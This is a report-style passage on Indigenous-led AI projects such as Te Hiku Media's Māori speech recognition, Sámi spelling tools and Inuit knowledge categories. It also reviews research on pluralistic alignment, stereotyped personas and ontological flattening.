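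## Reports from projects in which communities set the categories

Some Indigenous organisations have built AI tools themselves or helped researchers build them. Their reports describe who chose the categories, where the data came from, who holds it and how well the tools work.

### Māori speech

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that objected to Whisper, belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers. Indigenous Business Review reports that transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, so Te Hiku decided to build software to do it.

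The software needed recordings with matching text. Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud at the station. This produced too few recordings, so in 2018 it ran a public campaign. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that in ten days more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) also gives 300 hours and adds that Māori people annotated the recordings themselves. Annotating that much speech in ten days seems feasible because each phrase lasted only about five seconds and the text people read could presumably serve as the transcript.

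Te Hiku put the word error rate of its first recogniser at 14 per cent in the abstract of a talk at the University of Cambridge. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the rate fell from 27 per cent to 10 per cent over several versions. Over the same period, the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and Te Hiku replaced the original design with a newer one. The starting figures of 14 and 27 per cent probably come from different test recordings, so comparing 14 with 10 would understate the progress. Scoop (2024) reported that Te Hiku's tools transcribe Māori, correct pronunciation and turn text into speech with 92 per cent accuracy, the best in the world. One figure can't describe three such different tasks, but for transcription it would mean an error rate of about 8 per cent, close to the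 10 per cent in the 2024 paper.

Te Hiku's language specialists wrote transcription guidelines covering how to spell each word, where one utterance ends and whose speech to treat as the standard. One person transcribed each recording, and a senior specialist checked the transcript. Elders often pause in the middle of a thought, and software can wrongly mark the pause as the end of a sentence, so the transcribers kept the whole thought together.

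The specialists can also stop a release. In the far north, native speakers commonly pronounce *wh* as *h* but still spell it *wh*, so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions of the recogniser handled this correctly. A new version had a lower error rate overall but sometimes transcribed *whakamua* (forward) as *haka mua*, which means nothing. The specialists refused to release it with this fault. They were willing to accept another fault they found, confusion between the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because the results were still grammatical. Leoni and colleagues suspect that the model learned to write *h* for every *h* sound from 930 extra hours of English, full of words like "happy". Adding about 90 hours of speech from around the country and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between Māori and English fixed the problem and lowered the error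 rate further.

A single error rate can easily hide a fault of this kind. If a group g speaks a share w_g of the words in a test and has an error rate e_g, the overall rate is

E = Σ w_g · e_g.

Suppose elders speak 10 per cent of the words, and their error rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. If everyone else's falls from 10 to 8 per cent, the overall rate still improves, from 10 to 9.2.

Te Hiku built a benchmark, Te Taumata, that reports results separately for several groups of speakers. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues explain that the most important group is four native speakers born before 1930, who mostly grew up without English at home. Other groups include younger first-language speakers, people who learned Māori later, and people who mix Māori and English. As Te Hiku's speech recogniser got better with the elders, it got slightly worse with younger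 first-language speakers and mixed speech. Duncan and colleagues accept this because their main aim is to restore the sound of native speakers. However, they also expect younger speakers and learners to be the most likely users, so the choice disadvantages other Māori. Unlike with Whisper, those who disagree can take it up with an organisation that belongs to their own tribes, at least if they come from the far north.

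Duncan and colleagues also criticise FLEURS, a widely used multilingual speech test. Its Māori section consists of translated Wikipedia sentences read by four people, two of whom pronounce the language poorly. It mentions Māori people four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand. The translator used *taumaha*, which describes physical or emotional weight, for "heavy" traffic.

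Te Hiku's recogniser got worse on FLEURS as it got better at recognising the elders' speech. Duncan and colleagues take this as further evidence that FLEURS is unsuitable. They may be right, but the recogniser may also have specialised in the kind of speech in Te Hiku's archive. The benchmark of elders' speech comes from the same archive, and its creators acknowledge that it favours the northern dialect. An independent test with good speakers from other regions would help show which explanation is correct.

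A fixed list of labels still has limits when Māori are involved. James, Shields and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database*, worked with Te Hiku to label 66 million words of New Zealand parliamentary debates. Each word is labelled as Māori, English, a number, a symbol, ambiguous or unclear. Ambiguous words, such as *rite*, exist in both languages, and the researchers settled many of them by looking at the neighbouring words or checking by hand. Their rules label a word English if it contains a letter that Māori doesn't use, so "bonjour" counts as English, as does "iwis", an English plural of the Māori word for tribe. French words are mislabelled because the list has no label for French, although this affects very few words in parliamentary debates. Twi was labelled as Hawaiian in a web dataset for the same reason.

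### Who looks after the recordings

According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, Te Hiku holds its recordings as a *kaitiaki*, or guardian, and contributors keep ownership of what they gave. The Kaitiakitanga licence sets out what others may do. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that anyone who wants to connect software to Te Hiku's language tools must first sign a legally binding agreement. The agreement forbids them to use the tools for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data, or to build collections of Māori language data. Without that last condition, a company could use the recogniser to produce cheap training data for a competing product.

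Birhane and colleagues contrast this with Masakhane, a volunteer network of more than 400 people that built translation benchmarks for 39 African languages. Sharing such work freely lets other researchers improve on it, but also lets companies profit from it without supporting the volunteers. Te Hiku avoids this, but has fewer outsiders to improve or check its work. It also has to judge which uses benefit Māori. Because the 2018 campaign collected voices from around the country, Te Hiku, which answers to five northern tribes, now makes that judgement for people from many other tribes.

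In 2026 Te Hiku still relies on public money. Scoop reported in 2019 that Te Hiku's language platform, Papa Reo, had won a government grant of about 13 million New Zealand dollars. The grant runs for seven years from 2020, according to RNZ, the country's public broadcaster, so it is nearly over. Te Hiku has worked with RNZ on terms that forbid reuse of recordings beyond what was agreed and require a review of how well the tools handle dialects and names no longer in use.

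Other Māori language projects have made different choices about control. Tukaki's *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (2026) describes the Māori Language Commission's work with Google on the pronunciation of place names. That work will reach far more people than Te Hiku's own apps, but Google keeps the product. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice that two researchers, Keegan and Eng, made from less than eight hours of good recordings, although developers usually recommend hundreds. The voice can run offline on a local machine, which makes it a more realistic example to follow for a people with no broadcaster and no grant.

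### Written rules for Sámi

Developers of Sámi language tools in Norway give people control in another way, by relying more on written rules than on training data. The Sámi Parliament began a spelling checker project in 2004 that later moved to the university in Tromsø. Linguists list word stems and write rules for their many endings, and software turns these into spelling checkers and keyboards. A joint Sámi language body decides which spellings are standard.

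Linda Wiechetek and colleagues, who work on these tools, defended this approach in *The Ethical Question* (2024). They object to gathering whatever Indigenous text is on the web, because much of it doesn't follow the current standard, some is machine-made, and developers who can't read the language won't notice either problem. Copyright is another concern. The Sámi text collections in Tromsø have an open part and a closed part, because some authors and publishers agreed only to limited use.

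A linguist who finds a mistake in a spelling checker can correct the rule and know exactly what has changed, whereas Te Hiku had to add hundreds of hours of speech to fix one sound. But such rules can't transcribe an interview or answer a question about health care, so they can't produce the Sámi chatbots that some Sámi politicians want. A checker built on a strict standard can also mark an older speaker's dialect as an error, much as the faulty Māori recogniser did.

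### Inuit categories for research papers

In *IKTRACE*, university researchers and Inuit partners in Arctic Canada tried to establish categories of knowledge. The project began with a four-day workshop on muskoxen in Cambridge Bay, Nunavut, in January 2024, where Inuit participants explained how the animals matter to their food, livelihoods and culture. The researchers and community participants then worked out a scheme of categories in calls between March 2024 and December 2025. The researchers already had a relationship of more than ten years with the Kitikmeot Heritage Society, an Inuit organisation.

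The scheme has nine domains:

- knowledge holders and communities;
- governance and sovereignty;
- Indigenous knowledge systems;
- land, environment and resources;
- food systems and sovereignty;
- health and well-being;
- cultural materials and practices;
- research and collaboration;
- socio-cultural concepts.

Inuit partners defined terms in their own frame of reference. Some entries, such as Inuit laws and safe butchering practices, would be hard to find in an ordinary environmental vocabulary. The domains that group these entries look more like the headings of a research grant. A muskox hunt would fall under the separate domains of land, food and cultural materials, although the workshop had used muskoxen to explain how the three belong together. The project stores its results as a knowledge graph, a network of linked terms, which could restore some of these connections.

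The researchers applied the scheme to 417 public documents on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages in all. They drew up separate lists of labels for three methods instead of having the software use the nine domains directly.

| Method | Labels | Items found | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names of people, places and organisations, and terms for knowledge | 20 | over 100,000 | one expert read 20% | 94.87% accepted |
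| Finding sentences similar in meaning to a category | 11 | over 6,500 | three experts read 35 each | 65% correctly categorised, 78% useful to communities |
| Extracting set fields with a language model | 10 | over 64,000 | preliminary inspection | some invented or misattributed relationships |

The second method turns each category into an average. If e₁, …, eₙ are the embeddings of a category's example terms, the prototype for category c is

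p_c = (e₁ + … + eₙ) / ‖e₁ + … + eₙ‖.

Dividing by the length of the sum gives every prototype the same length. The software keeps a sentence if its similarity to a prototype, measured by the angle between them, is at least 0.5. Inuit partners helped choose the terms behind the categories, but a general-purpose model, trained mostly on English written by other people, determined how close each sentence was to each category.

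The 94.87 per cent figure is for the easiest task. Recognising that the Inuit Circumpolar Council is an organisation takes less understanding than recognising whether a paper treats Inuit as contributors or as passive subjects. The software scored 65 per cent on the harder task, and with only 105 items the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 74 per cent. Each item had a single reviewer, so it is unknown how often reviewers would have agreed. Acceptance rates also don't measure what the software missed, which is the first thing to check if the worry is that research leaves knowledge out.

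All the reviewers were researchers who work closely with Indigenous communities. They may know what community members would say, but community members haven't yet been asked to check the results. IKTRACE plans to ask them. The project used a commercial language model service that doesn't let users choose or see the underlying model. The graph's files are on the research group's server, and its datasets and code are on a public website. This fits poorly with the principle of possession in OCAP, which the project cites. The documents were already public, but some date back to 1990, and the people they describe may not have agreed to this use.

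### Choosing the purpose but keeping standard categories

In two other projects, communities decided what the software was for but kept many of the categories scientists would have used. In Kakadu National Park, in Australia's Northern Territory, Bininj Traditional Owners regard magpie geese as a sign that the country is healthy. They wanted to know whether a floodplain was recovering from para grass, an introduced weed that crowds out the plants the geese depend on. They worked with rangers, government scientists and Microsoft, using image recognition software to look for geese and para grass in drone pictures. *Indigenous-led responsible innovation* (2021), by Jennifer Macdonald and colleagues, describes how Traditional Owners also helped write the rules for flying the drones over their land.

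A biologist would accept the labels "magpie goose" and "para grass". Bininj people decided that these two mattered, where to look and what a change in their numbers meant. The software never had to classify country as healthy, because people who know the place judged that themselves. This seems a good way to keep knowledge in its context, at least when the software's task is as narrow as counting. The project also reported that geese returned after rangers treated the weed. That is encouraging for the rangers, but it is evidence about weed control and rainfall as much as about the software.

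The US government holds Hawaiian-language schools to account using tests written only in Hawaiian. Most of the statisticians who analyse the results can't read the questions, which are written by people who aren't statisticians. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann, 2025) describes using commercial AI to connect the two groups.

In October 2025 they examined 58 questions with odd results, such as strong pupils doing no better than weak ones. Google's NotebookLM compared each question with the test programme's manuals and with questions that had worked well. Anthropic's Claude, which had no direct access to the secure test material, then turned the analysis into plain advice. A member of the Hawaiian programme's staff had to approve everything before the question writers saw it. Any English paraphrase was temporary, and the Hawaiian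 text remained authoritative.

The six briefs identified problems such as ambiguous wording. They relied on standard American measures of difficulty and depth of knowledge, so the programme's control came from its policy and the power to reject advice. This may be enough for finding an ambiguous question, but if a test's definition of "depth" undervalued the way a Hawaiian *kumu* teaches, the system would help writers conform to that definition. The programme's rules require its data to stay under community control, but this also depended on Google deleting session histories and Anthropic honouring an opt-out from training.

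### Permissions that travel with data

Te Hiku can enforce its licence against people who have to sign it, but most Indigenous material is in libraries, museums and databases that others run. Traditional Knowledge Labels are meant for these collections. A community chooses digital tags that explain where a recording comes from and how others should treat it, and the institution displays them beside the record. Kukutai describes how the Passamaquoddy tribe has labelled wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Related Biocultural Labels cover research data such as genetic sequences. One indicates that a community has set conditions for consent, another that the community is open to commercial use, and a third that several communities have rights in the same material. Three Māori tribes have applied these labels to a national database of plants, fungi and microbes.

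Traditional Knowledge Labels carry information for which CARE and OCAP set only general requirements. The labels help people who already want to do the right thing, but Kukutai says that they have no legal force and that New Zealand's privacy law doesn't recognise collective privacy either.

Institutions also have to know what they hold before anyone can label it. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) argues that New Zealand's universities can't track the Māori research data in their systems and so don't know how much they have. For example, a tribe can't attach conditions to a set of interviews if neither it nor the university knows they are on an old hard drive.

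The IEEE's 2025 recommended practice sets out common fields for recording how data connect to a people and a place, and lists AI among its intended uses. If developers filled in these fields, a community could find out which datasets contained its material. But these records survive only if everyone who copies the data copies them too. Developers who build training sets from the web usually extract the plain text and discard most of the rest of the page. A label might survive as a few stray words, but the model would process them as more training text, not as an instruction.

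Websites can give web crawlers instructions in a standard file called robots.txt, which lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Compliance is voluntary, though some developers take the file seriously. The makers of Apertus, a Swiss language model released in 2025, went back and removed text from sites that had since barred AI crawlers. But the file can only allow or refuse a visit, so it can't express a condition such as "for learners, but not for commercial products". Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that websites' robots.txt files often conflicted with their own terms of service.

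Whoever runs the website also controls the file. The Library of Congress decides which crawlers may visit its pages, so the Passamaquoddy could ask it to keep AI companies out but couldn't do so themselves. The same problem applies to the debates that James and colleagues labelled. The Kaitiakitanga licence covers their database, but the speeches are on the New Zealand Parliament's public website, where a company can collect them without seeing the licence.

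Nobody seems to have measured how often crawlers or model developers respect Traditional Knowledge Labels. One case suggests that communities have to enforce their terms themselves. IKTRACE reports that a project on Algonquian dictionaries, which forbids unauthorised data mining, found that somebody had extracted its material. The project demanded that the material be deleted from AI repositories, but deletion doesn't remove it from models already trained on it. An archive could learn more by checking its server logs for crawlers that fetched labelled pages. It could also plant a harmless invented sentence on such a page and see whether later models complete it. A match would be strong evidence that a model had trained on the page, but the lack of one would prove little, because models don't memorise all their training data.

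Technical barriers are more reliable than labels because they don't depend on strangers' goodwill. Āhau, a Māori company, makes an app in which families record their genealogies, which many Māori regard as sacred. The app encrypts the records and stores them on the family's own devices or on a computer their kin group owns, so the company has no database of them to sell or lose. Mukurtu similarly lets communities hide items from people without permission. But encryption protects only what a community hasn't yet released, and relatives who lose their devices or passwords may lose the genealogy too.

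### Would outside categories have done worse?

None of these projects had a comparison group. Te Hiku's error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent while it collected more than ten times as much data, adopted a better design and had language specialists check the results. An outside company with the same recordings and no Māori staff might have achieved most of that improvement. The episode with *whakamua* is better evidence for community control than the error rates are, because each step is visible. The new version scored better on the standard measure, the specialists found a fault the measure had missed, and the repaired version was better by both the measure and the specialists' judgement. An outside company could have hired the same specialists, but it would also have had to let their judgement override the score.

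The builders also wrote most of the accounts. Te Hiku's staff wrote the papers about its recogniser and its benchmark, and a member of the programme and a contractor wrote the one on Hawaiian tests. Builders know details that nobody else does, and Leoni and colleagues are unusually frank about a version that failed. But builders have funders and communities to satisfy, and they choose what to measure. Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann judged their system by whether its reports were complete, accurate and acceptable to reviewers, and they conclude that AI can strengthen human expertise. A better test of that would be whether pupils' results the following year made more sense on the rewritten questions than on questions that writers had revised without AI.

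Birhane and colleagues warn that crude measures can also undervalue this work, because benefits such as new skills or a sense of control come slowly and a cost-benefit analysis may miss them. This is a fair reason to use several measures, including interviews with people who took part and people who stayed away, but not to assume the benefits exist. Birhane and colleagues also note that participation tends to exclude the worst-off, who may lack the time or contacts to join.

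A comparison would be fairly easy for IKTRACE. Researchers could run the same software on the 417 documents twice, once with the Inuit scheme and once with a standard environmental vocabulary, and ask Inuit readers to judge the results without knowing which was which. If the readers couldn't tell the two sets of results apart, the scheme would not have improved the output, though it might still matter to the people who made it.

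Unreported failures are harder to deal with. If 20 of 100 community projects succeeded and all 20 published accounts, but only 10 of the 80 failures did, readers would conclude that two-thirds of projects work. The projects that people write about are also unlike most others. Few peoples have a radio archive going back to 1990, a large public grant and a language that tens of thousands of people speak well.

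Researchers could study whether such projects succeed by starting from public lists of grants, which name projects before their outcomes are known, and asking every grant holder what happened. For example, MBIE's *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, a page from New Zealand's business ministry, describes a two-year Te Hiku project that began in October 2023 with just under a million New Zealand dollars. The project aimed to develop Māori language technology to help researchers bring ancestral knowledge and science together on climate change. This is a much harder test of categories than transcription, because someone must decide what counts as knowledge about the climate.

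## Trials of technical methods for pluralistic AI

None of the community projects had a comparison group. Machine learning researchers have run better-controlled trials of what they call pluralistic alignment, training or designing AI to serve several sets of values or perspectives rather than a single average. Hardly any of these trials involved Indigenous people, so they mostly test whether the methods work at all.

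### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three ways in which a model can be pluralistic.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. If R is the set of all pairs of questions and reasonable answers, the window for a question x is

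W(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R},

and a model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x).

A steerably pluralistic model takes a question x and a perspective a, such as a culture or a school of philosophy. Its answer M(x, a) has to reflect that perspective faithfully.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer y as often as a chosen population G does:

P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x).

If someone asks whether a river is alive, an Overton-pluralistic model would explain the range of views people hold. A steerable model would answer from within whichever tradition the user named. If a tenth of the population thinks rivers are alive, a distributional model would answer "yes" a tenth of the time.

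A small people could lose out under any of these definitions. Five thousand people in a country of 300 million are hardly a significant part of the population, so their view might enter the Overton window only if someone took the evidence for it into account. Sorensen and colleagues themselves warn that steering can reduce a group to a stereotype, that matching a population repeats its most common views most often, and that a general chatbot has no obvious population to match. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that inequality shapes the distribution of opinions. If boarding schools stopped most of a people from learning what a plant was for, a model that matched today's opinions exactly would reproduce that loss of knowledge.

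In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) surveyed 70 works published up to October 2026. Only 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a real group of people to compare the model with. They found 18 attempts at distributional pluralism, 16 at steerable pluralism and four at Overton pluralism, counting some papers more than once. None of the four Overton attempts examined which answers a particular country or social group considers reasonable, though Indigenous peoples would probably most want to know this.

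### How well models cover, match and imitate people's views

For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant gave their own view on three of 60 questions, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group holding it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average, and a model's score was the share of viewpoints its answers covered.

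On gun control, for example, there were six viewpoints. An answer that covered only stricter laws (61 per cent of participants) and one mixed position (5 per cent) would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint counted in proportion to its number of supporters, the same answer would score 0.66, so weighting greatly reduces the penalty for leaving out small groups.

The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of them covered it would raise the score to only 0.687. On the weighted measure, a model that always satisfied the largest group and no one else would have scored 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. All eight models are now out of date. The standard was also demanding, since people who agree with one another may still disagree about whether an answer represents them.

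The test can't detect views that nobody in the sample holds. About 60 people answered each question. Native Americans make up 1 to 3 per cent of the US population, depending on who is counted, so probably only one or two of them answered each question. That is too few to form a group, and a model could ignore their views without lowering its score.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views after a user revealed their own belief.

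Overton and distributional pluralism can conflict. Sorensen and colleagues reported early evidence that training on people's preferences makes a model's answers less varied than a population's. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes this largely to trained models dropping unhelpful answers and combining several views in one longer response. Different users therefore get more similar answers, each containing more views.

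Training a model to match a population's answers works fairly well for multiple-choice questions. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tests this on a small model, with about a billion parameters, using data from US opinion polls. Jo measured how far probability would have to move along the scale of answers to turn the model's distribution into the public's. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Without this training, using the poll results to adjust only the setting that controls how random the model's choices are reduced the distance to 0.17. More than half of the gain was therefore possible without the model learning what people think about any particular issue.

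Open-ended questions were harder. Jo used the quiz show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer questions such as what people can read besides books. The untrained model gave none of the people's answers for about 30 per cent of questions, and training reduced this to 20 per cent. Training on one political topic helped with another topic only if the two were related, and the model trained on quiz answers became worse at creative tasks. A developer who matches a model to opinions about schools should therefore not expect it to have learned anything about sage, and would need to check what else the training had changed.

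A close match can also conceal the loss of differences between peoples. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, had four models play survey respondents from several countries, 300 per country. They calculated how much each country's answers differed from the average of all the countries, and compared the simulated differences with the real ones:

preservation = 100% × (difference among simulated countries) / (difference among real countries).

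Giving each imaginary respondent a detailed biography usually produced the closest match to the real answers, but preserved only 14 to 59 per cent of the difference between countries. Naming only the respondent's country exaggerated the difference to between 184 and 501 per cent of its real size. The biographies drew on a list of traits that took no account of nationality, which may partly explain why they understated the difference.

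Chae and colleagues also took the real answers to a values survey and replaced each country's answers with the average across countries. This erased every difference between the countries, yet by a standard measure the resulting error was only 9.3 per cent of the typical error in the models' own simulations. A developer who looked only at that measure would hardly notice the loss, and would be even less likely to notice if differences between peoples within a country disappeared.

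### Stereotyped personas

Steering a model by naming a group tends to produce an outsider's idea of that group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this on four models from 2023 with 3,200 human participants. It had the models answer as members of 16 groups in the United States, then compared the answers with what members wrote about themselves and what outsiders wrote when imitating them.

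When asked what life is like for a person with impaired vision, the models gave answers that were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to answers from people with impaired vision in 18 of 24 comparisons. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The problem is not confined to marginalised groups, since answers about life as a white person were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons. It disappeared in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

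Wang and colleagues attribute their findings to the fact that web pages rarely identify their author's group, and pages that do name a group are often written by outsiders. None of the 16 groups was Indigenous, but this explanation fits peoples whom missionaries, officials and anthropologists have written about for centuries. Other studies report similar problems. *A Tale of Two Identities*, an audit of 1,512 invented personas, found that models overemphasized racial markers and culturally coded language. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) reports that models did better with dominant groups.

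There are partial remedies. Wang and colleagues found that using a name typical of a group, in place of the group's label, often brought answers closer to what members wrote. Making the model's choices more random restored some variety. It is probably better to steer with things that members have actually said, and to check the result against other things they have said. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring

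Δ = D(P₀, P_g) − D(P_s, P_g),

where P₀ is the model's default distribution of answers, P_s its distribution after steering, P_g the group's real distribution, and D a measure of distance. If Δ is positive, steering has moved the model towards the group. A model that has merely become more exotic would fail this test.

Steering can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, though. Most of the models that Uzor and colleagues tested could rarely explain Igbo customs, and telling such a model to answer as an Igbo elder would mainly change its tone. In TreeProbe, showing models a solved example raised the top score by only about five points.

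### Keeping minority judgements in the data

All three kinds of pluralism need data that preserves minority judgements. Developers often collect several labels for an item and keep only the most common one. The simplest alternative is to keep every annotator's label, along with whatever the annotators have agreed to disclose about themselves. A developer can then calculate the majority label, or a separate result for each group, without asking the annotators again. However, in a community of a few hundred people, these records could easily identify the annotators.

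Developers can also model groups separately and combine the results:

P(y | x) = Σ α_k · P_k(y | x),

where P_k is the model for group k and the weights α_k add up to 1. With weights in proportion to population, a people that makes up 1 per cent of a country can change the probability of any answer by at most one percentage point. Equal weights give it far more influence, but the result then depends on how somebody has drawn the groups. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective in two can increase its influence although nobody has changed their mind. By the same arithmetic, merging hundreds of peoples into one group called "Indigenous" would reduce theirs.

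Roughly speaking, Modular Pluralism, a system from 2024, uses a main model to combine text from models of particular communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to offer several views by itself. This is simpler to run but makes it harder to tell where a view came from.

Estimates for a small group are unreliable, so statisticians often pull them towards the overall average, for instance with

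p̂ = (n·p_g + m·p) / (n + m).

Here n is the number of people from the group, p_g the share of them who gave an answer, p the share of everyone who gave it, and m the weight given to the overall average. Suppose all four annotators from a community label a plant as medicine, only 4 per cent of all annotators do, and m is 10. The estimate for the community is then 31 per cent, which implies that most of its members disagree with every member who took part. Such an adjustment is sensible for noisy measurements, but it relies on the disputed assumption that the group resembles everybody else.

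Linking several category schemes to the same items avoids averaging them. A photograph of sage could have a botanist's species name in one field and an Indigenous community's term in another. Libraries in New Zealand similarly add Māori headings beside those of the Library of Congress. *IKTRACE* attached concepts from its community-informed scheme to existing research papers. *Plurification in/of language technology* (2026) draws on the work of the computer scientist Fausto Giunchiglia, who developed formal methods for aligning ontologies and terminologies.

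Such links have to allow for "partly overlaps" and "no equivalent" as well as "same as". Otherwise a program will treat *ixim* as a translation of *Zea mays*, and the idea of maize as an ancestor will again be lost. TAMI's designers avoided this problem by building in almost no categories, but outsiders can make little use of its contents.

Retrieval gives a model documents to consult when answering a question, without changing the model itself. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Domains for LLMs*, tried this with an encyclopaedia about the Hakka, a non-Indigenous minority in Taiwan. They built a test of 10,158 multiple-choice questions from 1,693 entries. Without the encyclopaedia, Llama 3.1 scored 75.97 per cent, the lowest of four models. With it, Llama scored 90.20 per cent, higher than the other three scored without it. Its score on recall questions rose from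 61.61 to 91.08 per cent, but its score on creative tasks rose only from 80.57 to 84.70 per cent.

The testers took their questions from the same documents that the model could consult. The trial therefore shows that retrieval can supply facts that someone has already written down, which is a real gain for a people with a good archive. It didn't test how a model would handle an elder's account that contradicts most of its training data. Retrieval lets a community apply its own access rules, as Mukurtu does, but if a company hosts the model, every passage the model consults passes through that company's computers.

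### One photograph, 100 annotators

Suppose 100 people label a photograph of ceremonial sage, and only four of them come from the community that uses it in ceremony. Those four choose "medicine", while 80 of the others choose "plant" and 16 choose "decoration".

| Method | What the system returns |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Plant", every time |
| Distribution matching | "Plant" 80 per cent of the time, "decoration" 16 per cent, "medicine" 4 per cent |
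| Steering to the community's perspective | "Medicine", for users who ask for that perspective |
| Showing all reasonable answers | All three, if 4 per cent is enough support for an answer to count as reasonable |

Distribution matching keeps "medicine", but a user would see it about once in 25 attempts, with no indication of who had chosen it. A developer might not notice if it vanished altogether. A common measure of the match is the total variation distance,

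TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. A model that answered "plant" 84 per cent of the time, "decoration" 16 per cent and "medicine" never would be only 0.04 away from the annotators. Wu and Bodhwani give a similar example and recommend checking separately for answers that have disappeared.

Steering looks like the best of these methods, at least for users who know there is a perspective to ask for. Keeping every annotator's label, reweighting the groups or retraining the model can't recover an objection that the labels don't record. For example, if the four annotators think outsiders should not see the photograph at all, they can only pick "medicine" as the nearest label or skip the item, because the list has no label "not to be shown".

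Adding the label "Not to be shown" to the list would not be enough. A majority vote would keep the photograph up, 96 to 4. A system that matched the distribution of answers would hide it 4 per cent of the time. A steerable system would hide it from users who asked for the community's perspective and show it to everyone else, which is close to the opposite of what the community wants. A system that presented all reasonable answers might display the photograph with a note that some people think nobody should display it. "Not to be shown" is a decision about who may see something, and a system can respect it only if its developers give somebody the authority to make it.

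### Ontological flattening

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, makes a general argument of this kind. A system can offer many answers, or serve many users, while everyone has to work within one fixed set of categories. Mushkani calls the resulting failure ontological flattening and sets four conditions for diagnosing it:

- People contest the concept, or its meaning depends on context or history.
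- The AI system fixes it as a restricted category, a stand-in measure, a rule for combining judgements or the target of a test.
- Disagreement, uncertainty, abstention or context disappears, gets treated as noise or becomes unavailable to later users.
- The people affected have no meaningful way to contest or revise the choice.

The photograph of sage meets all four criteria. Simplification alone does not, and Mushkani accepts that AI needs to simplify. Simplification is legitimate if the system has a limited purpose, its makers explain their categories and record known dissent, and the people affected can appeal. A plant identification app could meet these requirements without including any prayers.

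Mushkani also distinguishes outcome pluralism, which is diversity in what a system outputs, from procedural pluralism, which gives affected people a share in deciding the system's categories, evidence and rules. All three of Sorensen and colleagues' definitions describe outcome pluralism. A system can have either kind without the other. For example, Te Hiku, a Māori organisation, chose to favour elders' pronunciation, which made the recogniser slightly worse for some other Māori speakers.

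A share in a decision can mean a chance to comment, a role in the design, a defined right to decide, a veto over a release, or a right of appeal to a named person who must reply. The four annotators would need a veto, because four votes out of 100 would leave the photograph where it was.

The fourth condition makes the diagnosis rather easy to avoid. If a community appealed against a category and lost, the system might no longer count as flattening, even though the category had not changed. Procedural pluralism also needs limits. Mushkani gives the example of a model of public space whose definition of safety treats the presence of marginalised people as a danger, and argues that developers should reject such categories openly, give reasons, and provide a route of appeal.

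### Three urban cases

Mushkani's evidence comes from three projects about streets and public spaces. None of them is an Indigenous case.

For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked with 30 community organisations in Montreal over two years. Workshop participants proposed 634 concepts connected with good public spaces. Together with the researchers, they merged and ranked these into 35 criteria and then six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. The resulting dataset has 37,710 comparisons between AI-generated images. In each comparison, an annotator saw two images and up to three criteria, which the software picked at random, and moved a slider towards the better image for each criterion.

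The training method needed a single winner for each pair, which was decided by a majority vote among one annotator's judgements rather than among different people. If an annotator preferred the left image for safety and comfort but the right one for inclusivity, the left image won by two criteria to one. If an annotator preferred the left image on three of the six criteria and the right image on the other three, the winner depended on the random selection. Training did not use neutral ratings, though *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation that covers the same dataset, treats them as a result worth preserving.

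Mushkani and colleagues retrained an image generator on 35,510 of the comparisons and used the other 2,200 for testing. Annotators preferred the retrained generator in about 700 cases and the original in about 300, and were neutral in about 1,100. Paths and seats became clearer in the images, but ramps, tactile paving and multilingual signs did not appear reliably.

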